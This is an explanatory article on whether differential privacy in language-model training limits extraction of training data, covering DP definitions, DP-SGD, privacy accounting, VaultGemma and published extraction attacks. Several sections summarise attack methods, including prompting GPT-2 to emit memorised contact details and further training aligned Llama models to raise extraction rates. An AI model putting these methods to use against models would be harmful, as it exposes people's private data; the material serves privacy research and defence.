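# Does differential privacy applied to a language model's parameters limit the extraction of its training data?

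## What does it mean to put the noise on a model's parameters?

Differential privacy (DP) is a mathematical condition on computations that use sensitive data. It requires that removing any one piece of the data would barely change the probability of each possible result. Statisticians first wanted it for publishing figures from confidential databases. Engineers now also train language models under it, because ordinary language models can reproduce passages of their training text, including names and telephone numbers.

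A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text before it. Its parameters, or weights, are the numbers that determine those predictions; a small model has about a billion. Training starts with random parameters and adjusts them over many steps, each using a batch of records. A record is whatever the privacy analysis counts as one piece of training data, such as a sequence of tokens, a document, or everything one person wrote. At each step, the training program computes a gradient, a list with one number per parameter showing how the prediction error on that batch would change if the parameter moved slightly. It then moves each parameter a little in the direction that lowers the error.

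Putting noise on a model's parameters means randomly changing their values, either by adding noise to the gradients during training or by adding it to the parameters once at the end. The training text is unchanged.

### The definition

Take two training sets that are identical except that one of them contains one extra record. These are neighbouring datasets. Let M be a randomised procedure that turns a dataset into a result; here M is a whole training run and the result is a set of weights. Dwork and Roth (2014), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, call M (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbours D and D′ and every set S of possible results,

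Pr(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · Pr(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

Suppose S is the set of all weights that would make the model complete a certain sentence with one woman's telephone number. The probability of ending up with such weights when her record is in the training set is at most e^ε times the probability when it is not, plus δ. The bound also holds with D and D′ swapped, so her record cannot make an outcome much less likely either. The probabilities come from the random draws inside the procedure, not from anyone's uncertainty about the data. The factor e^ε is about 1.1 when ε is 0.1, 7.4 when ε is 2, and 22,000 when ε is 10.

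Dwork and Roth's smallest example is a survey technique that social scientists devised for embarrassing yes/no questions. Each respondent flips a coin. On tails they answer truthfully. On heads they flip again and answer "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. A person whose true answer is yes answers "yes" with probability 3/4, and a person whose true answer is no answers "yes" with probability 1/4. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so the procedure has an epsilon of ln 3, about 1.1, and a delta of zero. Someone who thought there was a 10% chance that a neighbour broke the law can raise that estimate to at most 25% after hearing a "yes". The researcher can still estimate how many people have the trait. If 30% have it, about 40% will answer "yes", and doubling that share and subtracting one half recovers the 30%.

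In the survey, neighbouring datasets differ in one person's true answer, whereas in the definition above, one dataset has an extra record. This difference matters when comparing published values of epsilon. *How to DP-fy ML* (Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues, 2023), a practical guide from Google, estimates that at the same epsilon, a guarantee against replacing a record is roughly twice as strong as one against adding or removing a record, because a replacement is a removal followed by an addition.

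The usual advice is to keep delta far below one divided by the number of records. A procedure that publishes each record outright with probability δ satisfies the definition with an epsilon of zero. With a million records and a delta of one in a million, it would on average expose one person completely. Ponomareva and colleagues point out that the Gaussian noise used in machine learning does not fail in this all-or-nothing way, because for any smaller delta the guarantee still holds at some larger epsilon.

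Google DeepMind's *VaultGemma*, an open language model with one billion parameters, was trained from scratch with such a guarantee. Its epsilon is at most 2.0 and its delta at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, and each record is a sequence of tokens. *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal, 2025) restates the definition of differential privacy in a way that turns these numbers into a limit on an attacker's error rates. Suppose an attacker tries to tell which sequences were in the training set and wrongly flags at most one in every hundred that were not. At an epsilon of 2, the attacker can correctly flag at most about 7.4 in every hundred that were.

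What the guarantee protects depends on what counts as a record. A sequence-level guarantee hides one sequence. If one person's messages fill forty sequences, it protects the forty together much more weakly, by a rule called group privacy. *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) argues that language has no universal unit of sensitive information, so any boundary is somewhat arbitrary. It makes this point mainly about the prompts that users type, but the same is true of training text. A secret may take up four words of a document or be scattered across several documents, and the person who sets the boundary rarely knows which.

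### How much noise

*Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, 2006) bases the amount of noise on sensitivity, the most that a result can change between any two neighbouring datasets, which differ in one record. For example, a count of the documents that mention a certain disease changes by at most 1 when one document is added, so its sensitivity is 1. When the result is a long list of numbers, such as a gradient or a set of weights, the sensitivity for Gaussian noise is the largest straight-line distance between the lists computed from two neighbouring datasets.

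The Gaussian mechanism computes the true result f(D) and adds to each number in it an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. With Δ for the sensitivity, the textbook formula is

σ = Δ · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε

For the disease count, with an epsilon of 0.5 and a delta of 10⁻⁵, σ is about 9.7. If the true count is 40,000, the published figure will usually be within 20 of it. That is accurate enough for nearly any purpose, yet nobody can tell from the figure whether a particular document was in the dataset. The size of the dataset does not appear in the formula, so the noise is the same for a count of 40 as for a count of 40,000. This is the basic reason DP suits large datasets better than small ones.

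The formula holds only for an epsilon below 1, and people who train language models usually work above that. Balle and Wang (2018), in *Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy*, derived the exact condition for any epsilon. The mechanism is (ε, δ)-differentially private if and only if

Φ(Δ/2σ − εσ/Δ) − e^ε · Φ(−Δ/2σ − εσ/Δ) ≤ δ

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below t. A computer finds the smallest σ that satisfies this in an instant. For an epsilon of 2 and a delta of 10⁻⁵ it is about twice the sensitivity. Balle and Wang also proved that at high epsilon the noise must shrink no faster than 1/√ε, while the textbook formula shrinks it as 1/ε. Anyone who pushes the old formula far enough out of its range will therefore add too little noise and report a guarantee that does not hold.

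All of this requires a finite, known sensitivity. A sum of arbitrary numbers has no finite sensitivity, because the extra record could hold any number, and a neural network's gradient has the same problem. DP-SGD, the standard method for training under DP, solves this by shortening any record's gradient that exceeds a fixed maximum length before adding noise. Bounding the sensitivity of the finished weights is harder, because they depend on a record through every step of training. For the kind of optimisation that deep networks need, nobody has a tight bound on how far one record can move them.

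### Four places for the noise

A developer can add noise to the training text, the gradients, the trained weights or the model's answers. Ponomareva and colleagues classify differential privacy methods mainly by where the noise is added and what can then be safely released.

| Where the noise enters | What outsiders may safely see | Who still handles data without noise |
|---|---|---|
| Text | The noised text and anything made from it | Only each contributor, if contributors add the noise themselves; otherwise whoever adds it |
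| Gradients | The noised gradients, every intermediate model, the finished weights, all answers | The trainer |
| Finished weights | The noised weights and all answers from them | The trainer, who must also guard the intermediate models |
| Answers | A limited number of answers | The trainer, and whoever runs the model |

Noise usually hurts a model less the further from the raw data it is added. Noise on the text does the most damage, because it has to protect the text under every possible use, including a person reading individual examples. Noise on the answers does the least damage when there are few answers, but each one weakens the privacy guarantee. This adds up quickly for a language model, because every generated token is a separate release. If the noise is instead added to the gradients during training or to the weights afterward, the model can answer any number of questions without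 weakening the guarantee further.

Adding noise to a model's parameters under differential privacy protects the training records, not the parameters, which the trainer releases. When Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani (2026) write in *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* that differentially private training "protects the model parameters", they mean that the guarantee holds even against someone who has the parameters. Wherever the noise is added, D and D′ in the definition are two training sets. The location of the noise determines from whom the records are protected and how much usefulness is lost.

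When noise is added to the gradients, the trainer still sees the original data. *LLM-CEG* (2026), which covers DP-SGD training on patient records, describes the records entering training unmodified, with noise added only between computing the gradients and updating the weights. NIST, the US standards agency, describes a "privacy barrier" between a trusted curator, who holds the data, and an analyst, who sees only noised results. Someone who reads the published weights of a DP-trained model is on the analyst's side of that barrier. DP does nothing to stop people on the other side, such as a dishonest employee at the company that trained the model or a thief who copies the training corpus.

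The two ways of adding noise to parameters also differ in which versions of the model they protect. When the trainer adds noise to every gradient, the standard analysis assumes that all the noised gradients are public, so the guarantee also covers intermediate versions of the model. When the trainer adds noise only once, at the end, the intermediate versions and the final model before that step contain no noise, so leaking any one of them undoes the protection.

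DP is a property of the algorithm, not of the data, as Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal stress, so nobody can establish it by inspecting a file of weights. Two training runs, one with DP and one without, could by chance produce the same weights. A model's users therefore have to trust the trainer's account of the run.

### Attacks that nobody has invented yet

DP's guarantee covers future attacks as well as known ones, which matters because attackers keep finding better methods. This follows from a property called post-processing, which means that nothing anyone does to a DP result, without going back to the data, can weaken the guarantee. Dwork and Roth prove this in a few lines. Let g be any deterministic procedure applied to the weights, let S be any set of outcomes of g, and let T be the set of all weights that g maps into S. Then the outcome of g is in S exactly when the weights are in T.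 The definition of DP already limits how much one record can change the probability of T, so the same limit applies to S, with the same epsilon and delta. If g makes random choices, its result is an average over deterministic procedures, and the limit still holds.

An extraction attack on published weights is a procedure of this kind. It may send the model a million prompts, examine the weights directly, train the model further on other text, or use a technique not yet invented. The proof assumes no limit on the attacker's computing power or other knowledge. If the record containing a given passage was in the training set, the probability that the attack produces the passage is at most e^ε times the probability that the same attack would produce it from a model trained without that record, plus δ.

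The privacy guarantee still holds if recipients of a noised result remove the noise. Balle and Wang recommend doing this with statistical methods that use what is publicly known about the noise, and they found that it greatly improves accuracy in high dimensions.

The guarantee extends to anything computed from the noisy parameters only if the computation does not go back to the data. Text can still get out by a route that the noise does not cover. For example, the trainer may have built the tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens) from the same private text, or picked the training settings by comparing results on it. Ponomareva and colleagues warn that many academic papers leave such steps out of the privacy calculation. If a company trains a second DP model on the same records, the two guarantees combine, and in the simplest accounting their epsilons and deltas each add up.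 Rounding in computer arithmetic can also break a mechanism that is correct on paper.

### Facts the model would have learned anyway

A finite epsilon limits only the difference that a record itself makes to the trained model, and does not remove that difference. *LLM-CEG* therefore claims more than the definition of differential privacy supports when it states that a model trained with DP-SGD learns what the patient records have in common and memorises no single patient's data.

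Dwork and Roth explain the second point with a medical study which finds that smoking causes cancer. An insurer who knows that a man smokes may then raise his premiums. This harms him, but it would have happened whether or not he took part in the study, so under the definition the study leaked nothing about him. Similarly, a language model trained under DP can learn that people with a certain job in a certain town tend to hold certain views, and someone can apply that pattern to a person who does not appear in the training data.

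A useful model cannot guarantee that a reader will learn nothing new about anybody, so a definition of privacy cannot demand it. Dwork and Roth imagine a reader who believes that everyone has two left feet. Any accurate database will change that reader's opinion about every person in it. This limit will not satisfy everyone whose information is at stake, and Ponomareva and colleagues accept that DP does not fully match what people who contributed text expect of privacy.

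For extraction, the more pressing case is a specific fact that appears in many records. If fifty web pages give a man's home address, deleting one leaves forty-nine, and a model trained on those may well produce the address. This can happen without violating a record-level guarantee, even one with a very small epsilon.

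## How is training data extracted from language models, and which records come out?

A language model's weights can hold enough of a training passage for the model to output it word for word. A model has memorised a passage when it retains more of it than general patterns would let it predict. Extraction means recovering such a passage by querying the model or inspecting its weights. Most published attacks target models trained without differential privacy, so their results show how much training data attackers can extract without the noise that differential privacy adds.

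Researchers have not settled on one definition of memorisation. The survey *Training Data Extraction From Pre-trained Language Models* (Ishihara, 2023) groups the definitions into families. Under eidetic definitions, a model has memorised a string if some prompt makes it output the string and the string is rare in the training data. Approximate definitions also count outputs that differ slightly from the training text. Counterfactual memorisation is the difference in a model's expected error on a passage depending on whether the passage is in the training set. Like differential privacy, it compares training with and without particular data. Measuring it can take thousands of training runs, so experiments on large models nearly always test extraction instead.

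### How researchers test for it

In the usual test, called discoverable extraction, the tester gives the model the first 50 tokens (roughly 40 English words) of a 100-token passage from its training data and checks whether it outputs the other 50. The model normally uses greedy decoding, picking the most probable token at every step. The test assumes that the attacker already has the start of the passage. This is a generous assumption, though it holds for someone who has seen the opening of a form letter or a leaked email. Google DeepMind ran the same 50-token test on VaultGemma.

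Greedy decoding shows only whether or not a model reproduces a passage, and most chatbots instead pick tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities. A finer measure is the probability that the model produces the whole continuation, which is the product of the probabilities of its 50 tokens. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) report that one of Meta's Llama models, given the start of a passage from *The Great Gatsby*, produces the exact continuation with probability 0.143, or about once in seven attempts. Greedy decoding misses this passage because the continuation it produces differs from the book in small ways. They count a passage as extractable when the probability is at least 0.001, which requires its tokens to have an average (geometric mean) probability of at least 0.87.

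Both tests use real training text. The alternative is to plant an artificial secret, called a canary. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, added a sentence containing a random nine-digit number to the training data of a small network. After training, they computed the probability that the model gave to that sentence with each possible number in it, and sorted the numbers from most to least probable. The canary's position in this list is its rank, and its exposure is

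exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank)

There are a billion nine-digit strings, and log₂ of a billion is about 29.9, so a canary at rank 1 has an exposure of 29.9, the highest possible here, and one at rank 1,000 has an exposure of 19.9. If training on the canary had no effect, its rank would be random, and its exposure would be below 1 as often as above it. Each extra point of exposure halves the number of guesses an attacker needs when working down the list. In the experiment, the planted number ranked first, and the model gave it about 15 times the probability of the runner-up, which differed from it in only one digit.

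An ordinary user might not come across a secret with high exposure, because exposure measures the risk from an attacker who takes the time to compare complete candidates. In the same experiment, the most probable first digit was 0 but the secret began with 2, so greedy decoding would have failed at the first digit.

Memorisation also depends heavily on how much other text is in the training data. When Carlini and colleagues planted canaries in the training data of Smart Compose, Google's email completion model, a phrase that occurred once among a billion sequences had negligible exposure. Even 10,000 copies raised its exposure only to 10, which puts the phrase in the top thousandth of the candidates. In a translation model trained on 100,000 sentence pairs, four copies were enough for complete memorisation.

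### GPT-2 and the early findings

Apart from Smart Compose, these were small models, and many researchers expected large ones to be safer. They expected this because a model that has only memorised its training set predicts that set much better than new text, and large models showed little such gap. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, tested this on GPT-2, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had trained on 40 gigabytes of web pages. They generated 600,000 samples of text with the model and ranked them by signs of memorisation, such as GPT-2 giving a text a much higher probability than a smaller model did. They then checked 1,800 selected samples by web search and, with OpenAI's help, against the training data, and found memorised text in 604 of them.

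Most of the extracted text was news, log files, licences and similar public material, but 46 samples named individuals outside the news, and 32 contained contact details, half of them belonging to private people. The attackers did not need the start of any particular document.

Carlini and colleagues list nine random-looking memorised strings that each occurred in only one document, but that document repeated the string between 10 and 311 times. OpenAI also passed over the data about 12 times in training, so it is unclear whether one appearance is enough for a model to memorise a string. If a record is a whole document, all copies of a string lie in one record, but if a record is a sequence of tokens, the copies may be spread over several.

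The attackers also used repetition within a single document to compare models of different sizes. One page listed web links, each a different number of times. The largest GPT-2 reproduced every link that occurred at least 33 times, a model about a quarter of its size reproduced about half of those, and the smallest reproduced none. Extraction also depended on the prompt. The attackers had obtained many of the memorised samples by prompting GPT-2 with snippets of web text, but the same snippets did not reliably reproduce them. When the attackers instead supplied all the text that led up to a memorised passage, GPT-2 reproduced nearly every one.

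In the standard account that later work built on these observations, memorisation increases with the size of the model, the number of copies of a text in the training data and the length of the prompt (Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine, 2025, *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*). Model size can have a very large effect. Cooper and colleagues could extract 240 passages of *The Great Gatsby* from the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, 535 from the 13-billion version and 4,324 from the 70-billion version, counting both close and exact matches.

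### Text the model could have guessed

A model can also complete a passage it never trained on if the text is predictable, such as legal boilerplate, dates in a biography or the second half of a common phrase. If a tester runs the extraction test only on training text, every such success looks like memorisation. To correct for this, the tester can run the same test on similar text known to be absent from the training data.

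Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, tested extraction from OLMo 2 32B, an open model whose training corpus is public. They took 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries in the corpus and 5,000 from entries dated 2024, after the corpus closed, and gave the model the first 50 tokens of each. When the model had to produce only the next 10 tokens, it succeeded on 7.54% of the training passages. The test's false-positive rate, set from the later passages, was 1.84%, so about a quarter of the apparent extraction was ordinary prediction. With 50 tokens to produce, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%. The 0.04% came from a single later passage, which turned out to have been in the training data.

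A 50-token match is strong evidence of memorisation for encyclopaedia prose. It is weaker evidence for text that follows a set form, where even long continuations can be predictable. Cooper and colleagues propose setting the threshold from comparison passages that are absent from the training data. The tester computes the probability that the model gives to each of these passages, and counts a training passage as memorised only if its probability exceeds nearly all of theirs. With N comparison passages, the smallest false-positive rate that the test can certify is 1/(N+1), or about 0.02% for 5,000 passages.

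The comparison also identifies prompts that themselves supply the answer. An earlier research group searched automatically for short prompts that would make a model output a given sentence, and treated success as a sign of memorisation. Their method gets a famous remark by a hockey player out of Llama 2. But Cooper and colleagues got an equally good result for a remark that a basketball player made in 2026, which the model cannot have memorised because Meta trained it years earlier.

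Canaries avoid this difficulty because every candidate number is equally random and only one was in the training data. But random digits are unlike most real text, so results from canaries are weak evidence of how often a model will reproduce an ordinary paragraph.

A careful comparison can also reveal memorisation that nobody could exploit by sampling. Cooper and colleagues examined Llama 3.1 70B on *The Da Vinci Code*, with a newer book by the same author as the comparison. By that standard the model had memorised 68.5% of the book, but the bar was a probability of only 10⁻²¹. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

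1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model has a 0.001 probability of producing a passage on each attempt, about 3,000 attempts give a 95% chance of extracting it. At a probability of 10⁻²¹, the same chance requires 3 × 10²¹ attempts, which would take almost seven times the age of the universe at a thousand queries a second. With up to 100,000 attempts per passage, 12.3% of the book came out word for word. The term "extractable memorisation" therefore covers only passages that pass the comparison with text absent from the training data and can be extracted in a realistic number of queries.

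### Stronger attacks in 2025 and 2026

Much of the recent progress has come from counting near-verbatim copies of a passage as well as exact ones. A continuation that differs from the original only by a dash or a spelling reveals just as much, but there are too many possible near-copies to check them all, and estimating their total probability by sampling can take 100,000 attempts per passage. Cooper and colleagues search only the model's most probable continuations and add up the probabilities of those within five token edits of the original. This gives a lower bound on the total probability and takes about as much compute as generating 20 samples.

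The exact greedy test extracted 0.61% of 10,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2 32B. Counting exact continuations with a probability of at least 0.001 raised the figure to 1.42%, and including near-copies raised it to 2.57%. On 5,000 later passages the rates stayed close to zero, so lucky guesses do not explain the extra successes. For Llama 2 70B and *The Great Gatsby*, counting near-copies found 1,606 passages that the exact version had missed. For 1,289 of them, the model produced near-copies but could not produce the exact text under the sampling rule used. A developer who tests only for exact matches will wrongly conclude that such passages are safe.

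After the main training run, companies also train their chatbots to follow instructions and decline some requests. This training, often called alignment, makes extraction harder but doesn't remove what the model has memorised. Ko, Billa and colleagues (2025), in *Retracing the Past*, attacked several Llama models with 500 prompts each and no knowledge of the training text. They counted a response as a success if it contained at least 50 consecutive tokens from a large collection of public datasets. On Llama 2 70B, which is not aligned, up to 22.2% of responses succeeded. On two aligned models, the best rates were 18.8% and 10.6%, compared with 2.8% and 1.0% for an earlier attack. The attackers needed the models' weights and also did some further training on the aligned models, which anyone can do when the weights are public.

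These percentages are shares of the attacker's responses, so they do not mean that a fifth of the training data can be extracted. The attacker also accepts any training text that appears. Ko and colleagues illustrate leakage with a passage from an older style of attack, the psalm that begins "The Lord is my shepherd", which has many copies on the web.

An attacker can try to extract a particular passage by sampling many continuations of its opening and picking the most promising. Al Sahili and colleagues tested this on GPT-Neo 1.3B with 1,000 passages that each occur exactly once in its training data. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of each passage, generated 20 candidate continuations, and chose one without looking at the true continuation. In the best setting, the chosen candidate was exactly right for 50.7% of the passages, so a passage can be extracted after a single appearance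 in the training data. Choosing the most probable candidate did nearly as well as using membership inference scores, which estimate whether a text was in the training data. The passages come from a benchmark built for extraction contests, so 50.7% is not the rate for text drawn at random.

### How much copies matter

The most direct measurements of how duplicates in the training data affect extraction from recent models are in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (June 2026). Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech used models whose entire training corpora are public and searchable. Comma has 7 billion parameters and trained on openly licensed English text. DFM Decoder is a version of Comma with further training, mostly on Danish. OLMo 3 has 32 billion parameters and trained on about 6 trillion tokens, mostly from the web. They drew 1,000 documents at random from each corpus,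 prompted the model with the first 50 tokens of each document, and generated ten samples per prompt. They counted how often the next 50 tokens matched the document, and grouped the prompts by how many times the full 100-token passage occurs in the corpus.

| Model and corpus | One copy | 2 to 9 copies | 10 or more copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comma, English | 0.9% (938 prompts) | 1.1% (36) | 48.5% (26) |
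| DFM Decoder, Danish | 0.6% (941) | 4.4% (57) | 100% (2) |
| OLMo 3, mostly web text | 0.2% (86) | 0.9% (703) | 2.8% (211) |

In all three rows, the rate is highest for passages with ten or more copies. The size of the effect is much less certain. Comma's 48.5% is based on 26 prompts, so a few passages more or fewer would change it a lot, and the 100% for Danish is based on two. OLMo 3 is the larger model and has far more repeated passages in its sample, but it reproduces them at a much lower rate, so the number of copies does not determine the rate by itself.

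Part of the difference may come from how copies are counted. Comma was trained on 2 trillion tokens from a corpus of about 464 billion, so the model saw the average passage about four times even if the corpus contained it once. The count also covers only exact copies. A passage listed as occurring once may have near-duplicates that differ by a date or a name, and the model could learn most of the wording from those. Barmina and colleagues did not run the test on comparable text absent from the corpus, so some of the 0.9% may be predictable wording, although the Wikipedia results suggest that this is rare at 50 tokens.

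Repeated passages are more likely to be extracted, but far more passages occur only once. In the Comma sample, the 26 most repeated passages made up under 3% of the prompts but produced nearly 60% of the successful extractions, while the 938 passages that occur once produced about 40%. Removing duplicates from the corpus would therefore prevent many extractions, but a large share would remain.

Repeated sampling changed these figures only modestly. Comma reproduced the right continuation in 2.15% of all samples, and at least once in ten samples for 3.1% of the prompts. When a passage came out at all, it came out in about seven of the ten samples. Ten samples are too few to find passages near the 0.001 threshold, so an attacker who took more samples would extract more.

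Models also output a lot of training text that the prompt doesn't target. Barmina and colleagues measured how often an output contained 50 consecutive tokens from anywhere in the corpus. When the prompt was the start of a training document, this happened in 13.6% of Comma's outputs and 9.0% of OLMo 3's, several times as often as the correct continuation appeared. When the prompt was an everyday sentence, it happened in under 1% of outputs for both models. With no prompt, the rates were 17.7% for Comma and 41.4% for OLMo 3.

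Most of that unprompted text is of little concern. In a sample of the longest matches, about half of Comma's were licences and code, and 72 of OLMo 3's 100 were coding exercises and code. But 6.6% of Comma's unprompted outputs contained a matching stretch whose first 50 tokens occur only once in the corpus, compared with 5.1% of its outputs when the prompt was the start of a training document.

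## How does DP-SGD get noise into the parameters?

DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent) clips long gradients to a fixed length and adds noise at every training step. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016) set out the version that most developers now use, and Google DeepMind trained VaultGemma with it.

### One training step

Before training, the trainer chooses a clipping length C, a noise multiplier σ, a number of steps T and a target batch size b. If the dataset has n records, the sampling rate is q = b/n. At each step the program does the following:

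1. It draws a batch, including each record independently with probability q. The batch size therefore varies around b.
2. It computes a separate gradient gᵢ for each record in the batch. Ordinary training needs only the average.
3. It multiplies each gᵢ by min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖), where ‖gᵢ‖ is the gradient's length. A gradient longer than C shrinks to length C and keeps its direction, and a shorter one stays as it is.
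4. It adds up the clipped gradients, then adds to each entry of the sum an independent normal draw with standard deviation σC.
5. It divides the noisy sum by b.
6. It multiplies the result by the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of the step, and subtracts it from the parameters.

Suppose a model has two parameters, currently 1 and 2, with C = 1, σ = 0.6, b = 4 and a learning rate of 0.1. The random draw picks three records, whose gradients are (3, 4), (0.3, −0.4) and (−0.6, 0). The first has length 5, so the program scales it down to (0.6, 0.8). The other two are shorter than 1 and stay the same. The clipped gradients add up to (0.3, 0.4). If the two noise draws are 0.5 and −0.7, the noisy sum is (0.8, −0.3), and dividing by 4 gives (0.2, −0.075). The new parameters are 0.98 and 2.0075. The noise made the second parameter rise instead of fall, which is unsurprising with three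 records. With half a million records, the noise would be just as large, but the sum would usually be far longer.

Removing the first record from the batch changes the clipped sum from (0.3, 0.4) to (−0.3, −0.4), a distance of exactly 1, the most that any record can cause when C = 1. Without clipping, removing the same record would have moved the sum by 5, and the sensitivity would have no limit.

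Clipping without noise would not give differential privacy. Someone who knew the starting parameters and the other records in the batch could compute those records' clipped gradients and subtract them from the sum, leaving the exact clipped gradient of the remaining record. Some results would then be possible only if that record was in the dataset, and differential privacy allows such results only with a total probability of at most delta.

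The training data enters the calculation only through the noisy sums, and everything after that is post-processing. The guarantee for the whole run is therefore the guarantee for publishing all T noisy sums, and the update rule in the last step can change without affecting it. *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (McKenna, Huang and colleagues, 2025), for example, replaces the plain subtraction with Adam, which adjusts the step size for each parameter.

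### One sequence against the noise in VaultGemma

Google DeepMind trained VaultGemma for 100,000 steps with an expected batch of 517,989 sequences of 1,024 tokens each and a noise multiplier of 0.614.

In each step, one sequence contributes a clipped gradient of length at most C, and every parameter receives noise with a standard deviation of 0.614C. Across a billion parameters, the noise has a total length of about 19,000C, but an attacker who knows the direction of the sequence's gradient can ignore the noise in all other directions. Along that one direction, the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.614C, so the sequence's contribution can be about 1.6 times that standard deviation.

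An attacker who also knows every other sequence in the batch, and only has to decide whether this one was there, would be right about 79% of the time if the odds were even beforehand. Balle and Wang's exact condition gives such a step an epsilon of about 11 at VaultGemma's delta, so a sequence that is certain to be in a known batch has little protection.

The noise can be this small and still protect the sequence because the attacker does not know which batches contain it. Google DeepMind says the training data has 13 trillion tokens. If the packed dataset is about that size, it has about 12.7 billion sequences, and each has about a 1 in 25,000 chance of being in a given batch. On average, a sequence is used in about four of the 100,000 steps.

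Large batches also keep the noise small enough for the model to learn. After division by the batch size, the noise on each parameter is only about a millionth of C. McKenna and colleagues call this fraction the noise-batch ratio and use it, rather than the noise multiplier, to predict how well a model will learn. The noise multiplier mostly determines privacy.

### Adding up the privacy loss

The effect of random batches on a single step takes a few lines to derive. Let p be the probability of some result when the record is absent from the dataset. If the record is in the batch, the probability is at most e^ε · p, leaving delta aside. If the record is in the dataset but not in the batch, the probability is still p. The record enters the batch with probability q, so overall the probability is at most

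(1 − q) · p + q · e^ε · p = (1 + q(e^ε − 1)) · p

The step's epsilon therefore falls from ε to ln(1 + q(e^ε − 1)), and its delta from δ to qδ. When ε is small, the new epsilon is roughly qε, the form that *Preventing overfitting in deep learning using differential privacy* (2026) gives. For VaultGemma, a single step's epsilon falls from about 11 to about 1.4.

Simply adding up the epsilons of 100,000 such steps would give about 140,000, which is no protection at all. Google DeepMind reports an epsilon of 2 for the same run. Simple addition gives a much larger number because each step's epsilon describes a nearly worst case, and it is extremely unlikely that every step will be that bad. The privacy loss of a particular result is the logarithm of the ratio between its probability with the record and its probability without it. These losses add up over the steps, but they are random, and many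 are negative because the noise happened to make the result more likely without the record. Delta allows for the rare cases where the total is large, so the overall epsilon depends on the distribution of the total. Programs called privacy accountants compute that distribution.

When random fluctuations partly cancel, their total tends to grow with the square root of the number of steps. In the original paper, with 1% of the records in each batch, a noise multiplier of 4 and a delta of 10⁻⁵, the accountant gives an epsilon of 1.26 after 100 passes over the data and 2.55 after 400. Epsilon roughly doubled with four times as many steps. For the same runs, the best general-purpose theorem available at the time gave 9.34 and 24.22.

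*Large Scale Private Learning via Low-rank Reparametrization* (2021) restates the resulting rule for choosing the noise. The run is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

σ ≥ c₂ · q · √(T · ln(1/δ)) / ε

where c₂ is a constant. The rule holds only if ε is below another constant times q²T. For VaultGemma q²T is about 0.00017 and ε is 2, so the run is almost certainly far outside that range, and developers of such models compute epsilon numerically instead.

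Modern accountants treat each step as if the attacker sees a single number, which is the worst case for any model, dataset or loss function. If the record is not in the dataset, the number comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. If it is, the standard deviation is the same, but the mean is 1 with probability q and 0 otherwise. An accountant based on privacy loss distributions tabulates how likely each size of privacy loss is in one step, combines T copies of the table, and finds the epsilon that matches the chosen delta.

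An older kind of accountant, based on Rényi differential privacy, tracks only certain averages of the loss and gives a looser upper limit on epsilon. *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2024) compares the two kinds for a single pass of 10,000 steps, with a noise multiplier of 0.5 and a delta of 10⁻⁶. The Rényi accountant gave an upper limit of 3.43 and the newer kind gave 1.96. Both limits are valid, and the choice of accountant doesn't change how private the model is. Google DeepMind used the newer kind.

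VaultGemma's guarantee would be much weaker without random batches. With fixed batches, each pass over the data uses a given sequence once, at a step the attacker knows, and four passes at noise multiplier σ give the same privacy as one pass at σ/2. With VaultGemma's noise, epsilon would be about 25.

### If the attacker sees only the final model

The standard accounting assumes an attacker who has seen every intermediate version of the model, all 100,000 in VaultGemma's case. Someone trying to extract text from a published model has only the final version. It seems reasonable that this attacker should learn less, and researchers have spent years trying to prove it.

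They have succeeded for convex losses. The loss is the training error as a function of the parameters. It is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph, as in linear regression. If the loss is also smooth and the learning rate is small, a gradient step never moves two sets of parameters further apart. Any difference that a record made to the parameters early in training therefore cannot grow, and each later step adds fresh noise that helps hide it. Feldman and colleagues introduced this argument in 2018 and called it privacy amplification by iteration. Under stronger assumptions, the difference shrinks at every step and epsilon levels off as training continues, whereas under the standard accounting epsilon grows without limit.

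Neural networks have nonconvex losses. Kong and Ribero (2025), in *Privacy of the last iterate in cyclically-traversed DP-SGD on nonconvex composite losses*, also point out that the convex results leave out gradient clipping, which any real training run needs because nobody knows a network's largest possible gradient in advance.

*It's Our Loss* (Annamalai, 2024) shows that no such result can hold for every loss. It constructs a loss function that stores information in the model's parameter. At each step, the gradient function splits the current parameter into two parts. The high digits hold a running score of the evidence that the target record is in the dataset, and the low digits hold the latest noisy value. The function calculates how much evidence the latest value provides, adds it to the score, and erases the value. Because clipping limits each record's gradient, many records each contribute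 a small part of the score. The final parameter contains all the evidence that an attacker would have collected by watching every step.

Annamalai checked this with a privacy audit, which measures leakage by experiment. The auditor trains many models with a planted record and many without it, and an attacker guesses which are which. If the attacker wrongly flags 1% of the models trained without the record and correctly flags 20% of those trained with it, epsilon must be at least about ln(20/1), or 3. Over 10,000 training runs at each setting, the measured epsilon matched theoretical values of 1, 2, 4 and 10, even though the attacker saw only the final parameter.

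Nobody would train a language model with this loss, and Annamalai leaves open whether the losses used in practice have a property that rules out such behaviour. His result means that a proof for language models will have to use such a property.

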